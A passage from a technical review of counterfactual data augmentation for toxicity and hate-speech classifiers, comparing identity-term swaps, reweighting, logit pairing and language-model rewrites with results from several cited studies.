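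Harmless additions, the approach that Dixon and colleagues took with Wikipedia text, act directly on the excess. If $m$ comments contain a term, $t$ of them are toxic and the target rate is $b$, the number of harmless sentences needed is

$$n = \frac{t}{b} - m$$

In this example, the number of new sentences needed is 120/0.1 − 200 = 1,000, or five for every existing one. Swapping first would double that number, because each word would then need 1,000 harmless sentences.

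If the 1,000 added sentences share a recognisable style, the classifier can learn that "gay" is harmless in that style and toxic everywhere else. The sentences also contain no abuse, so they won't help a classifier that misses attacks on gay people, and may make it miss more.

### When a swap changes the correct label

The calculation for swaps assumes that every copy should have the same label as its original. Garg and colleagues call pairs that break this assumption asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay", which is an insult only because of the word "gay". Suppose 20 of the 120 toxic "gay" comments are like this. Swapping them creates 20 harmless "straight" comments labeled toxic, and a classifier trained on both versions may learn to treat "that's so" as the insult.

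Slurs are the clearest example of words that are hard to swap between groups. Most have no equivalent for other groups, so *Same Sentence, Different Construct* had to exclude them from its comparison between groups. Swapping the group in a slogan can also turn a harmless comment into a hateful one. For example, "black power" becomes "white power", a white supremacist slogan.

Stereotypes are harder to spot because the sentence may not contain any unusual words. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hateful post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post makes the same attack with "Hispanics" in place of "Mexicans", but not with "women".

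Changing which group a sentence names can also make a true statement false. "Women could not vote in Swiss national elections until 1971" becomes false if "women" is replaced with "men". The new sentence is still harmless, so its toxicity label remains correct, but a misinformation label would have to change.

Garg and colleagues tried to limit the effect to harmless comments by pairing only those with their swapped versions. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, while the toxicity of a toxic comment may depend on its target. During training, they penalised the classifier for scoring the two versions in a pair differently. Although the pairs included no toxic comments, the average change in score after a swap in toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms nearly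 alike, which also affected how it scored toxic comments.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each sentence was, and kept a swap only if the new version was at least as likely as the original. They compared this filter with the harmless-only rule on posts from Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts flagged). The last two columns give the spread of false positive rates across groups on harmless *New York Times* sentences.

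| Training method | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread, Gab | Spread, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.3 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| Penalty, all swaps of harmless posts | 70.0 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty, likely swaps only | 73.3 | 82.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The filter clearly helped, although likelihood is a crude test of whether a swap preserves the label. When annotators from the research team chose the better of two swaps, their choice matched GPT-2's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) trains a second classifier to predict whether a rewrite has changed the label, instead of assuming that the label stays the same.

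### Hiding the term, adding copies or penalising differences

Swapped sentences are only one way to make a classifier treat two groups alike. Garg and colleagues compared swapped copies (augmentation) with their placeholder (blinding) and their penalty for unequal scores (counterfactual logit pairing), using 160,000 Wikipedia comments. The penalty is the second term in the quantity that training minimises:

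$$\sum_{x \in X} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\left|g(x) - g(x')\right|$$

$J$ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction, $g$ gives the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of swapped versions of $x$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on equal scores. The table shows the toxicity probability when each of four words completes the sentence "Some people are ...". The last row uses $\lambda = 5$.

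| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blinding | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The worked example helps explain the blinding row. Replacing "gay" and "straight" with one placeholder pools their 500 comments, 30% of which are toxic, so the placeholder becomes a cue for toxicity. In the experiment, the placeholder alone scored 0.54. "Christian" scored lower because it was not on the list of terms to replace. Augmentation brought the scores for "gay" and "straight" closer together, as expected from the counts, but most of the gap remained.

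Logit pairing equalised the scores, but it made the classifier miss 83 toxic comments that it had previously caught, and catch only 20 that it had previously missed. Of the 83, 27 had an asymmetric counterfactual, while none of the 20 did. The penalty never assigns a label to the swapped sentence, so it avoids mislabelled copies, but it still pushes "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" towards the same score.

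Wadhwa and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their longer word list, and the two methods shifted errors in opposite directions. On toxicity data, the original classifier correctly identified 82.7% of toxic comments and 92.6% of harmless ones. Augmentation raised the first figure to 85.2% and lowered the second to 91.4%, while their strongest pairing penalty lowered the first to 73.3% and raised the second to 94.6%. The penalty cut the average change in score after a swap by about 90%, and augmentation cut it by about half. People running a website who worry most about missed abuse might still prefer augmentation.

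### The causal argument for augmentation

Adding swapped copies has a theoretical justification, which Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, set out. Let $y_i$ be the label of text $i$, and let $c$ be an attribute that goes with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, such as the group a comment names. Let $\hat{x}_i(c)$ be an estimate of how the text would have read with attribute $c$. For $N$ texts and $K$ possible attributes, training minimises

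$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\left(h(\hat{x}_i(c)), y_i\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction by classifier $h$. With perfect rewrites, this amounts to training on a population in which attribute and label are unrelated. The best classifier for that population also has the lowest worst-case error, however attribute and label happen to be correlated where people use it.

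The sum runs over every text and every attribute, and *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) imposes the same condition in a more general theorem. The worked example did not meet this condition because the two-way swap covered only the 500 comments that already named a group, so both words took on the toxicity rate of those 500. Full coverage would give all 10,000 comments a "gay" version, a "straight" version and a version with neither, and each set would be 10% toxic. A word list cannot do that, because most of the other 9,500 comments have no word to replace. A language model could add the mention, but many of the resulting comments would sound forced.

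The argument also rests on assumptions about the data:

- The attribute does not affect the correct label. Asymmetric counterfactuals violate this.
- The text contains enough information to determine the label without the attribute.
- Developers have recorded whatever influences both the attribute and the way the text is written.
- The rewrites are accurate.

Feder and colleagues illustrate the need for background records with hospital notes, where the attribute is the caregiver who wrote the note. One caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A language model that imitates this caregiver's style may invent blood pressure readings for another caregiver's patient. Similarly, a model asked to rewrite a comment to be about a different group could add topics that usually come up with that group. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges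 in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show that augmentation can fail to remove a spurious cue when the system writing the new versions only guesses the most likely context.

Reweighting takes less work because it needs no new sentences. It gives each comment the weight $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$, which makes the label $y$ and the attribute $c$ independent in the weighted data. In the worked example, each harmless "gay" comment gets a weight of 2.25 and each toxic one a weight of 1/6. The 80 harmless comments then count as 180 and the 120 toxic ones as 20, so 10% of the weighted "gay" comments are toxic.

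However, the result depends heavily on those 80 comments. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 200 weighted comments carry about as much information as 98 equally weighted ones. Across all 10,000 comments the loss is only about 2%, so it would hardly show up in a measure of overall accuracy.

Feder and colleagues make the comparison general with upper bounds on the error $R$ in the population where attribute and label are unrelated. Each bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For reweighting,

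$$R \leq \hat{R}_w + \sqrt{\frac{2 d_2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

and for augmentation,

$$R \leq \hat{R}_{\text{aug}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} D_c + \lambda_{\text{aug}}$$

$\hat{R}_w$ and $\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}$ are the errors on the weighted and augmented training data. The factors $d_2$ and $d_\infty$ equal 1 when label and attribute are independent and grow as the two become more closely linked, so reweighting needs more data when the bias is strong. Augmentation avoids these factors but adds $D_c$, the distance between the generated texts and the true counterfactuals, and $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$. Both are zero when the rewrites are perfect, but more data does not shrink $D_c$. In both bounds, $N$ counts only the original texts, not the generated copies.

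An experiment with restaurant reviews shows how much the quality of the rewrites matters. Researchers selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating (0.72), then tested classifiers on reviews without that link. The ordinary classifier was 64% accurate, and reweighting raised this to 68%. Their augmentation method reached 75%. For each review, it found others that had similar ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food, and had a language model rewrite the review in the style of those matches. Asking the model for more examples without this matching gave 62%, lower than the ordinary classifier. The experiment did not involve gender or race, and food mentions may be easier to change cleanly than a social group.

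A classifier that ignores the group entirely may still be unfair by some measures. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that which measures it meets depends on how the data arose. In a biography, the occupation shapes the text, so a classifier unaffected by swaps also has equal error rates across groups. In toxicity data, the text shapes the label, because people assign the label after reading the text. A classifier unaffected by swaps then has equal error rates if the group and label are linked only by how researchers selected the texts, and the link is purely spurious. If an outside factor influences both the group mentioned and the label, the classifier instead flags texts about each group at the same rate. A developer who wants equal error rates therefore needs to know why the group and the label are correlated before relying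 on swaps.

### Matching sentences to symptoms

The measures from the previous section help to identify which sentences a classifier needs.

| Symptom | What to add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change when only the group changes | Identity swaps in every direction, where the label survives | Both groups stay over-flagged |
| Harmless texts with one term outscore toxic texts without it (low BPSN AUC) | Harmless sentences with that term | More missed abuse |
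| The classifier confuses toxic and harmless texts about one group (low subgroup AUC) | Label flips of texts about that group | The term remains a sign of toxicity |
| The classifier misses abuse of one group (low BNSP AUC) | Toxic sentences about that group | More false positives |
| The training labels are wrong | Nothing until someone corrects them | Rewrites copy the mistakes |

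## Prompting a model to change the group a sentence mentions

Swapping identity terms with a word list takes little compute and gives predictable results, but it misses some references to a group and often produces nonsense. A language model can use the whole sentence as context, which fixes many of these mistakes but introduces a few new ones.

### What word lists get wrong

Rule-based programs can get even English pronouns wrong. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) tried two of them on a sentence about a woman kissing her friend's cheek in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. AugLy produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", and TextFlint changed nothing. Some word lists also leave out "Black" and "white" because the words so often describe colours, which is a serious gap for work on racial bias.

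Changing the group a sentence mentions is harder in languages with more inflection. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compiled 85 Dutch terms for social groups and found that swaps often gave adjectives the wrong ending or put an adjective where the sentence needed a noun. One swap turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

When a person's name is changed to one of another gender, the pronouns that refer to that person need to change too. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) describes a substitution method that changed Laura to Anthony in a biography but left "teaching herself" unchanged, because "herself" was not on its list of words to swap.

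Indirect references are the hardest to list. Fryer and colleagues searched forum comments for words associated with Islam and found "hijab", "mosque" and "sharia" as well as "Muslim". They could pair "mosque" with "church", but the best partner they had for "hijab" was "cross". They had no partner for "transition" in comments about transgender people. A swap can also fail even when a word has a listed partner. People usually write "athletes" rather than "cisgender athletes", so a comment about "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender athletes to mind.

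These errors are common in ordinary text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had one person judge samples of 100 sentences from news, web pages and Wikipedia. Plain word-list swaps were right for 40% of the sentences when the attribute was gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. When a language model chose most of the replacement words from the list and checked each finished sentence for grammar and factual sense, the figures rose to 77%, 78% and 46%.

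Part of that gain came from leaving sentences unchanged, since correctly deciding not to swap also counted as a success. For religion, the careful method changed about 1,200 sentences and the plain one 6,100. For age, they changed 1,300 and 18,000. Gender was easier because pronouns appear in sentences about any subject, whereas writers seldom mention a person's religion or age unless it is relevant.

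### "Make this not about Muslims"

Fryer and colleagues asked a model for the rewrite without requiring a list. They took comments of 10 to 45 words about Islam, Judaism, transgender people or other LGBQ+ people from the Civil Comments dataset. They kept a comment only if at least 80% of the dataset's raters agreed that it mentioned the group and at most 10% called it toxic. They left out toxic comments because many are toxic only due to a slur, and removing the slur would change the correct label.

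The team generated the rewrites with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. Each prompt contained seven sample rewrites on unrelated subjects (one made a scene at the doctor's scarier), followed by the comment to rewrite and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". Samples closer to the task worked worse. When the team used seven samples about transgender people, ending with one about a weightlifter from New Zealand, LaMDA's responses to 100 comments contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand.

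LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment, and a program discarded obvious failures such as exact copies. The remaining versions had to pass three automatic tests:

- A BLEU score above 0.5. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a rewrite shares with the original.
- A BERTScore above 0.5. This compares the two texts by meaning, using the internal representations of the language model BERT.
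- A small classifier, which the team had trained to recognise mentions of each group, had to put the chance of a remaining mention below 0.5.

The program ranked the remaining candidates by the average of BLEU and BERTScore and kept only the top one. If none remained, it tried again, up to five times.

This ranking favours rewrites that change too little. For two texts of the same length, BLEU is

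$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the rewrite that also appear in the original. Changing one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence gives 0.9, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and so a score of about 0.66. Changing two words a few places apart can leave no four-word sequence intact, and the score then drops to about 0.3 under a common correction for zeros. A short comment that mentions a group twice may therefore fail the test precisely because the rewrite is complete.

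Three of the paper's authors then rated the rewrites without knowing which method had produced them. They answered four questions about each one:

1. Is it fluent and consistent?
2. Does it still refer to the group, openly or by implication?
3. Should it have the same toxicity label as the original?
4. How close is it to the original in meaning, from 0 to 4?

On the fourth question, a score of 4 meant that the rewrite had only removed the reference. A 3 allowed a similar or neutral replacement, such as "people" for "Muslims", and a 2 allowed a change of topic or a small addition. A rewrite counted as good if it passed the first three questions and scored at least 2 on the fourth.

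For comparison, the team also tried deleting the words on their list, replacing them with Christian equivalents, and using Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model based on GPT-2. The table shows the results for a sample of 200 comments about Islam, as percentages of the rewrites each method returned.

| Method | Fluent | Reference gone | Same label | Good (meaning 2+) | Good with meaning 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
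| Deleting listed words | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Christian equivalents | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| LaMDA | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 | 39.3 |

For Islam, whose terms have unusually convenient Christian counterparts, substituting words from a list succeeded considerably more often than LaMDA. The two methods performed about equally on the other topics. LaMDA succeeded with 51% of comments for Judaism, 36% for transgender people and 48% for LGBQ+ people, compared with 50%, 35% and 50% for substitution, although the team tried substitution on only 20 comments per topic.

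Many of LaMDA's failures came from the ranking of its rewrites. In 200 cases where the top-ranked version failed, one of the raters looked through the discarded versions and found a plausible rewrite in 105. Picking those would have raised LaMDA's success rate across the four topics to about 75%. Better selection was the obvious improvement because LaMDA had already used the computing time to write the discarded versions.

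### What the rewrites showed about a toxicity classifier

Fryer and colleagues ran the good pairs through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. The average toxicity score of the comments about Islam fell by 0.15 after LaMDA's rewrites, by 0.17 after deletion, and by only 0.08 after a swap to Christian terms. The original comments were harmless, so these drops suggest that Perspective was penalising the mention of Islam itself. The team suspects that it penalised any mention of religion, which would explain why swapping one religion for another hid part of the effect.

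The three figures come from different subsets of comments because each method failed on different ones. LaMDA also had more freedom to change a comment's subject. In one comment, it replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. A drop in toxicity after such an edit is hard to attribute to religion. The deletion result is better evidence because the successful deletions changed nothing else.

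The experiment tested an existing classifier without retraining it. The team mentions that the rewritten sentences could also be used as training data, and suggests a stricter limit on changes of meaning for that use. With a minimum score of 3, LaMDA's success rate on Islam was 39%.

LaMDA removed the group from harmless comments, so training on the results would leave "Muslim" as strong a cue as before. To weaken the cue, a developer needs the opposite edit, which turns a harmless comment about another group, or no group, into one about Muslims. Fryer and colleagues deliberately avoided this because a language model may add stereotypes when it writes about a marginalised group.

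### Models trained to rewrite

A smaller model can learn the task from examples. Qian and colleagues had 524 online workers rewrite passages from books, Wikipedia and other sources over five months, which produced 98,583 pairs of texts. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, 15% race or ethnicity and 15% age. The team then trained BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, to produce the rewrite when given a passage, a word in it that refers to someone, and a target group such as "man" or "Asian". They call the trained model the perturber.

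On test passages, the perturber's output had a BLEU score of 86.7 against the human rewrites, compared with 80.6 for AugLy and 72.3 for TextFlint. Most words in a passage stay the same whatever the method, so a six-point difference is larger than it looks. The perturber got the example with the friend's cheek right. In a passage about Queen Victoria, it changed the name, title and pronouns to those of a King Victor, which is fluent but useless for a misinformation classifier.

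Qian and colleagues retrained classifiers after replacing training texts with the perturber's versions and keeping the labels. They then measured how many predictions changed when they swapped the groups in the test texts. For the language model RoBERTa, the average share of changed predictions across five tasks fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, while its average score on a slightly larger set of tasks fell from 84.3 to 83.9. In one task with little data, the share of changed predictions rose from 4.0% to 6.5%.

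The same perturber generated the training and test versions, so the classifiers may partly have learned patterns in its output. The tasks also included ones like sentiment and paraphrase, where the group rarely affects the answer. Qian and colleagues advise caution with hate speech, because some definitions cover only attacks on minorities or other marginalised groups. Under those definitions, a hateful text about women may no longer count as hate speech once it is changed to be about men.

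Tokpo and Calders wanted a rewriter that needs no human examples. Their system, FairFlow, starts from a single pair of words such as "she" and "he" and works in four steps:

1. A small classifier learns from that pair to recognise other gendered words in a large body of text.
2. A second model finds a partner for each word. It converts the word's numerical representation $z$ into $T(z)$, in which the first $k$ numbers carry the gender. It replaces those with the average for the other gender and converts the result back into a word.
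3. A program swaps the words. A language model flags any that look wrong in context, and BART fills the gaps with something more natural.
4. BART trains on the corrected pairs and learns to produce the whole rewrite itself.

The third step matters because a model trained on bad swaps reproduces their errors, as BART did when the researchers trained it on uncorrected word-list output.

They tested FairFlow by training BERT classifiers on three datasets. For Bias in Bios, the online biographies, they simplified the task to predicting whether a person worked in a male-dominated or female-dominated occupation. Jigsaw was a sample of Civil Comments with toxicity labels. ECHR contained case facts from the European Court of Human Rights, and the classifier predicted which group of states the defendant belonged to. They deliberately skewed the first two training sets. In the Jigsaw training set,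 for example, 77% of the toxic comments were about women. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between texts about men and women, followed by accuracy.

| Training data | Gap, Bios | Gap, Jigsaw | Gap, ECHR | Accuracy, Bios | Accuracy, Jigsaw | Accuracy, ECHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.000 | 91.2% | 88.5% | 97.6% |
| Plain word substitution | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 92.5% | 90.3% | 97.8% |
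| FairFlow with a hand-made list | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 93.0% | 90.8% | 98.1% |
| FairFlow with its own list | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 98.3% |

Every kind of swap helped on the two skewed datasets, where gaps in false positive rates also roughly halved. Accuracy rose because the test sets were balanced, so using gender as a shortcut no longer helped. ECHR had no gap to begin with, and plain substitution created a small one.

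It is much less clear whether FairFlow is better than plain substitution. The Jigsaw test set had about 1,000 comments, including roughly 250 toxic ones per gender, so the difference between 0.010 and 0.005 is about one comment. The fully automatic version did worse than plain substitution on Jigsaw, by seven or eight comments. It also changed the apparent gender of fewer texts (71% against 79%). Its text was more fluent, but that did not make the classifier fairer in this case.

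### A prompt for a current model

A general-purpose model can change the group a sentence mentions from an instruction alone, without a word list or special training. Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT did this well, though it skipped some names, especially those of public figures. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, was less reliable. When asked to replace Catholic with Muslim in a sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Catholicism, it wrote that he converted from Islam to Islam.

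Mistakes like these are easier to catch if the model lists its changes before making them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a paper on the explanations language models give for their answers, includes a prompt that specifies which details to change and which to keep. The following prompt combines that paper's prompt with the questions Fryer and colleagues asked their raters. No published experiment has tested the combination.

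> Below are a text, its label and the label's definition. Change the **gender** of **the main person** to **male**, and keep all other people and identities as they are. First, list every word or phrase that reveals this person's gender, including names, pronouns, family words, titles, clothing, organisations and customs. Second, give a replacement for each item. If a phrase states two identities, replace only the part about gender. Third, rewrite the text with these replacements, fix any grammar they break and change nothing else. Keep the tone, the spelling mistakes and any insults. Fourth, use the definition to decide whether the original label is still correct for the new text. Answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", with a reason. If the text depends on a slur, names a real public figure, or would become false or meaningless, write "no valid swap" instead.

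The words in bold change from one request to the next. Suppose the text is this comment, labelled harmless:

> Aunt Denise is a Black woman who coaches the boys' wrestling team, and she cut her maternity leave short to take them to the state final.

Listing the references to the coach's gender gives six items: "Aunt", "Denise", "woman", "she", "her" and "maternity leave". "Boys'" stays because it describes the team, and "Black" stays because it refers to race.

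**Choose the replacements.** These are "Uncle", "Dennis", "man", "he", "his" and "paternity leave". The new name should not suggest a different race.

The rewritten sentence is "Uncle Dennis is a Black man who coaches the boys' wrestling team, and he cut his paternity leave short to take them to the state final."

**Check the label.** The comment attacks nobody in either version, so "harmless" still holds.

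A typical word list would change "boys" to "girls" and "Aunt" to "Uncle" but leave "Denise" and "maternity leave" unchanged. The model's rewrite is better, though not perfectly equivalent to the original. A man coaching a boys' team is less remarkable, so the comment loses some of its point. That doesn't matter for a toxicity label, but it could matter if the classifier were meant to detect comments about women in sport.

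Suppose the sentence "Women like her belong in the kitchen" is labeled "sexist", and the model rewrites it as "Men like him belong in the kitchen". The rewrite is grammatical, but it no longer repeats the familiar demand that women stay at home, and whether it is sexist depends on the definition. If asked whether the label still applies, the model should answer "no" or "unsure", and the developer should leave the rewrite out of the training data.

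The prompt includes an instruction to keep insults because a politer copy of a toxic comment would have the wrong label. It contains no sample rewrites because LaMDA readily copied the subject of its samples. If a model needs sample rewrites, the developer should vary their subjects widely.

### One replacement or many

Swapping each group with a single partner is simple, but it can hide bias that the two groups share, as the Christian substitutions did with Perspective. Using more partners can also help in training. When Wadhwa and colleagues augmented toxicity data with swaps from ten word pairs, the average change in score after a swap barely moved (0.0084 before, 0.0086 after). With their longer, automatically built list, it fell to 0.0045. On hate-speech data, the average change fell from 0.067 to 0.057 with ten pairs and to 0.031 with the long list, but AUC also fell, from 0.828 to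 0.816 and 0.806 respectively. The test used pairs from the long list, so the comparison favours that list.

Copying each comment for every other group can add many comments to the training data and raise the share that are toxic. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments name one of seven groups, and that 30% of those 500 are toxic, compared with 10% of all 10,000. Writing six copies of each of the 500, one for each other group, adds 3,000 comments and raises the overall toxic share to almost 15%. Writing one copy of each, with the new group chosen at random, adds 500 comments and raises the share to 11%, and it still puts each group's name into many contexts.

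Somebody also has to decide which replacements are sensible. Bauer and colleagues had a language model choose replacement groups either from a fixed list or freely. With the list, it turned "coming out as a woman" into "coming out as old". It also changed the colour in a Dutch idiom, literally "to make someone black", that means to discredit someone. When it chose freely, it usually stayed within the right category and even adapted names, but it once replaced a football club's colours with levels of education. Giving the model a short list for each category, such as gender or religion, and letting it decline would probably avoid most of these errors.

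Removing the mention of a group is easier than finding a substitute, and it is useful for testing. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care, compares several edits of the same case. One changes both the name and the gender, a second changes only the gender word and pronouns, a third replaces the name with another of the same gender and race, and a fourth deletes the name and gender but keeps the age. If the first edit changes a model's answer, the second can show whether the gender word and pronouns are enough to do so.

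Hiding identity terms from a classifier during training can make it miss more abuse. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced these terms in hate-speech data with placeholders, swapping one identity term for another no longer affected the classifier's scores. But the share of hateful posts it caught fell from 84% to 73%, while its accuracy on harmless posts rose from 67% to 75%.

### Non-binary gender and combined identities

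Most of these methods treat gender as male or female, including FairFlow, the experiments of Görge and colleagues, and the method of Parihar and colleagues, which flips gender words before a language model adds context. Qian and colleagues include a third option, "non-binary or underspecified", but this label groups different cases together, since "they" can refer to a non-binary person, to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know, or to several people.

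A prompt can remove the ambiguity of "they" by stating that the text is about one non-binary person and giving the pronouns. Changing "she" to "they" will not by itself train a classifier to treat the word "non-binary" as harmless, because the word never appears. If the classifier gives that word too much weight, the rewrite has to include it in a natural place.

Automatic checks can also remove valid sentences about transgender people. Görge and colleagues use "The man is pregnant" as an example of an invalid swap in their checking prompt, but some transgender men become pregnant. Qian and colleagues kept passages in which a person's gender and body parts did not match the usual expectation, so as not to exclude transgender people. A developer building a classifier for comments about gender should probably keep such passages too.

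When a sentence mentions a combined identity, the prompt needs to state which part stays the same. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* uses the example of a "gay man", who becomes a "gay woman" if the gender changes and a "straight man" if the sexual orientation does. Names also signal both race and gender. Changing only the gender word for a patient called Keisha leaves a male patient with a typically female name, so *EQUITRIAGE* takes replacement names from lists matched by race and gender.

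A prompt that changes a person's gender can easily overlook their partner. If a woman has a boyfriend and the rewrite makes her a man, he is now gay unless the boyfriend changes too. The checking prompt of Görge and colleagues accepts a sentence in which only the "boyfriend" a woman hopes for has changed, to a "girlfriend". The grammar is fine, but the edit changes her apparent sexual orientation along with her partner's gender. If the classifier's score then changes, nobody can tell which of the two caused it.

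### Tests with newer models

Few studies have retrained a text classifier on identity swaps written by a recent language model and compared it with one trained on swaps made from a word list. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) swaps gender words and flips the label in the same rewrite, so the effect of the swap alone is unknown. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compares pronoun swaps with a language model's paraphrases, not with swaps written by the model.

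The Dutch experiment by Bauer and colleagues comes closest. They took 2,649 social media posts that named a group and generated swaps in four ways. Two used the language model, which either chose the new group freely or picked it from the list. The other two took swaps from word lists. One of these kept swaps to which GPT-2 assigned at least as high a probability as the original, and the other matched each word's category and grammatical role. They then retrained a Dutch version of BERT on each set and tested it on short templates such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]". The middle columns show how much the classifier's output changed with the group, and the last shows how unequal error rates were between groups. Lower is better in all three.

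| Training data | New posts | Change, toxic templates | Change, harmless templates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 21,562 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Word list, likelihood filter | 49,104 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Word list, matched by grammar | 20,393 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.36 |

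All four methods nearly eliminated the differences on harmless templates but increased them on toxic templates. The language model wrote better Dutch, but the word list with the likelihood filter produced the fairest classifier. That method also supplied more than twice as many posts as any other, so its advantage may come from the number of posts. The classifier trained with posts from the language model with a free choice had more equal error rates than the one trained with posts from the grammar-matched list, despite having fewer posts.

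The paper also reports an overall F1 of 0.61 for both language-model methods and 0.79 for both word-list methods, and suggests that the model's rewrites added noise. But these figures appear to be different kinds of average. When the four classes in the paper's detailed results are weighted equally, every method scores between 0.61 and 0.63, about the same as the original classifier.

On toxic templates, free rewriting cut the differences between skin-colour terms from 0.31 to 0.14 but doubled those between gender terms, from 0.10 to 0.21. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps caused the increase. Another possibility is that some hateful posts stopped being hateful when the group changed but kept their old label. Nobody checked the labels of the generated posts one by one, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

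## Prompting a model to rewrite sentences so that the label changes

A label flip pairs two nearly identical texts with opposite labels, so a classifier can get both right only by relying on the words that changed.

For a linear classifier this is exact. Let $\phi(x)$ count the words in text $x$, let $w$ hold a weight for each word, and let $b$ be a constant. The classifier flags $x$ when $w \cdot \phi(x) + b > 0$. To flag a hateful text $x$ and pass its harmless rewrite $x'$, it needs

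$$w \cdot \left(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\right) > 0$$

and every shared word cancels out in the subtraction. Networks such as BERT are not linear, but training on such pairs pushes them the same way.

By the same reasoning, a flip can do harm. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that rewrote the sexist sentence "I do not like female engineering teachers" as "I do not like female managers teachers". If the new sentence enters the training data as "not sexist", the classifier would learn from the pair that the word "engineering" is sexist. Deleting "female" instead would make the new label correct, but the classifier would then learn to treat "female" as a sign of sexism, because that is the word that differs. A flip can reduce bias only if it changes the label while keeping the identity term.

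### People against three generators

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues compared label-changing rewrites written by people with those from three generators. Their sexism data had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 harmless texts, and online workers had rewritten many of the sexist ones to be harmless. Their hate-speech data had 6,503 hateful and 5,759 harmless texts, and expert annotators had rewritten hateful texts to be harmless and harmless texts to be hateful.

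The oldest generator was Polyjuice, which makes general-purpose edits. The user sets the type of edit with a control code such as "negation" or "lexical". Polyjuice has no code for making a sentence harmless, so its edits change the label only by chance. The other two, Flan-T5 (a small open model with 0.8 billion parameters) and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), follow written instructions. Their prompt, which was close to the one the human workers had received, was to remove as much hate speech as possible with as few changes as possible and to write sentences that somebody might really say.

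The team assumed that every machine rewrite had the opposite label from the original sentence. They knew this was optimistic, but checking each label by hand would have defeated much of the purpose of automating the rewrites.

They then trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data. Flips made up half of the hate-speech training set and a quarter of the sexism training set. They trained one more classifier on a mixture of human and machine flips. They tested the classifiers on data from the original sources, from three other sexism datasets or four other hate-speech datasets, and from HateCheck.

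Human flips made the classifier worse on data from its own source but better on almost all the outside datasets. ChatGPT's flips came a close second, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 generalised poorly. Human flips worked best for hate speech, but for sexism the mixture did better than human flips alone, which is not clear from the paper's title.

ChatGPT wrote three rewrites of each of about 13,500 texts and labeled about 102,000 test texts for $162.22. A single human rewrite of each text would have cost about $8,800 at the $0.65 per rewrite that Kaushik and colleagues paid their workers.

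### Flips that did not flip

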